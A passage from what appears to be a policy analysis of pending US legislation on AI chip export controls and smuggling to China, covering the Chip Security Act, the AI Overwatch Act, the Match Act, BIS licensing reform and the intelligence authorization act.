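Some of these ideas may soon become law. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The House's final version includes three export-control bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), which reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass them within days:

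- The Chip Security Act, as its sponsors introduced it in 2025, would require location checks on controlled AI chips and make exporters report credible signs of diversion.
- The AI Overwatch Act aims to stop companies from selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act is intended to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by companies such as ASML, a Dutch manufacturer.

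The Chip Security Act would reduce BIS's need for secret intelligence the most, while the AI Overwatch Act could increase it. A ban would give licensing officers fewer difficult decisions but make smuggled chips more valuable in China.

The Megaspeed affair gave new momentum to the bills, which lawmakers had worked on for months. Last year Nvidia, with the White House's backing, led a successful campaign to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill.

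In June 2026, senators introduced a separate bipartisan bill, the Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act. It would reform licensing and create technical advisory committees (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). The committees could help BIS understand new chips, but they wouldn't give it intelligence about smugglers.

Congress can most directly change what the spy agencies do through the intelligence authorization act. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes this year's act. The version the House Intelligence Committee approved in July prioritized AI, open-source intelligence, counterintelligence, spending and oversight, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). Export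 enforcement wasn't on that list. But Congress sets much of the detailed intelligence budget in a classified annex, so it could pay for more work on chip smuggling without announcing it.
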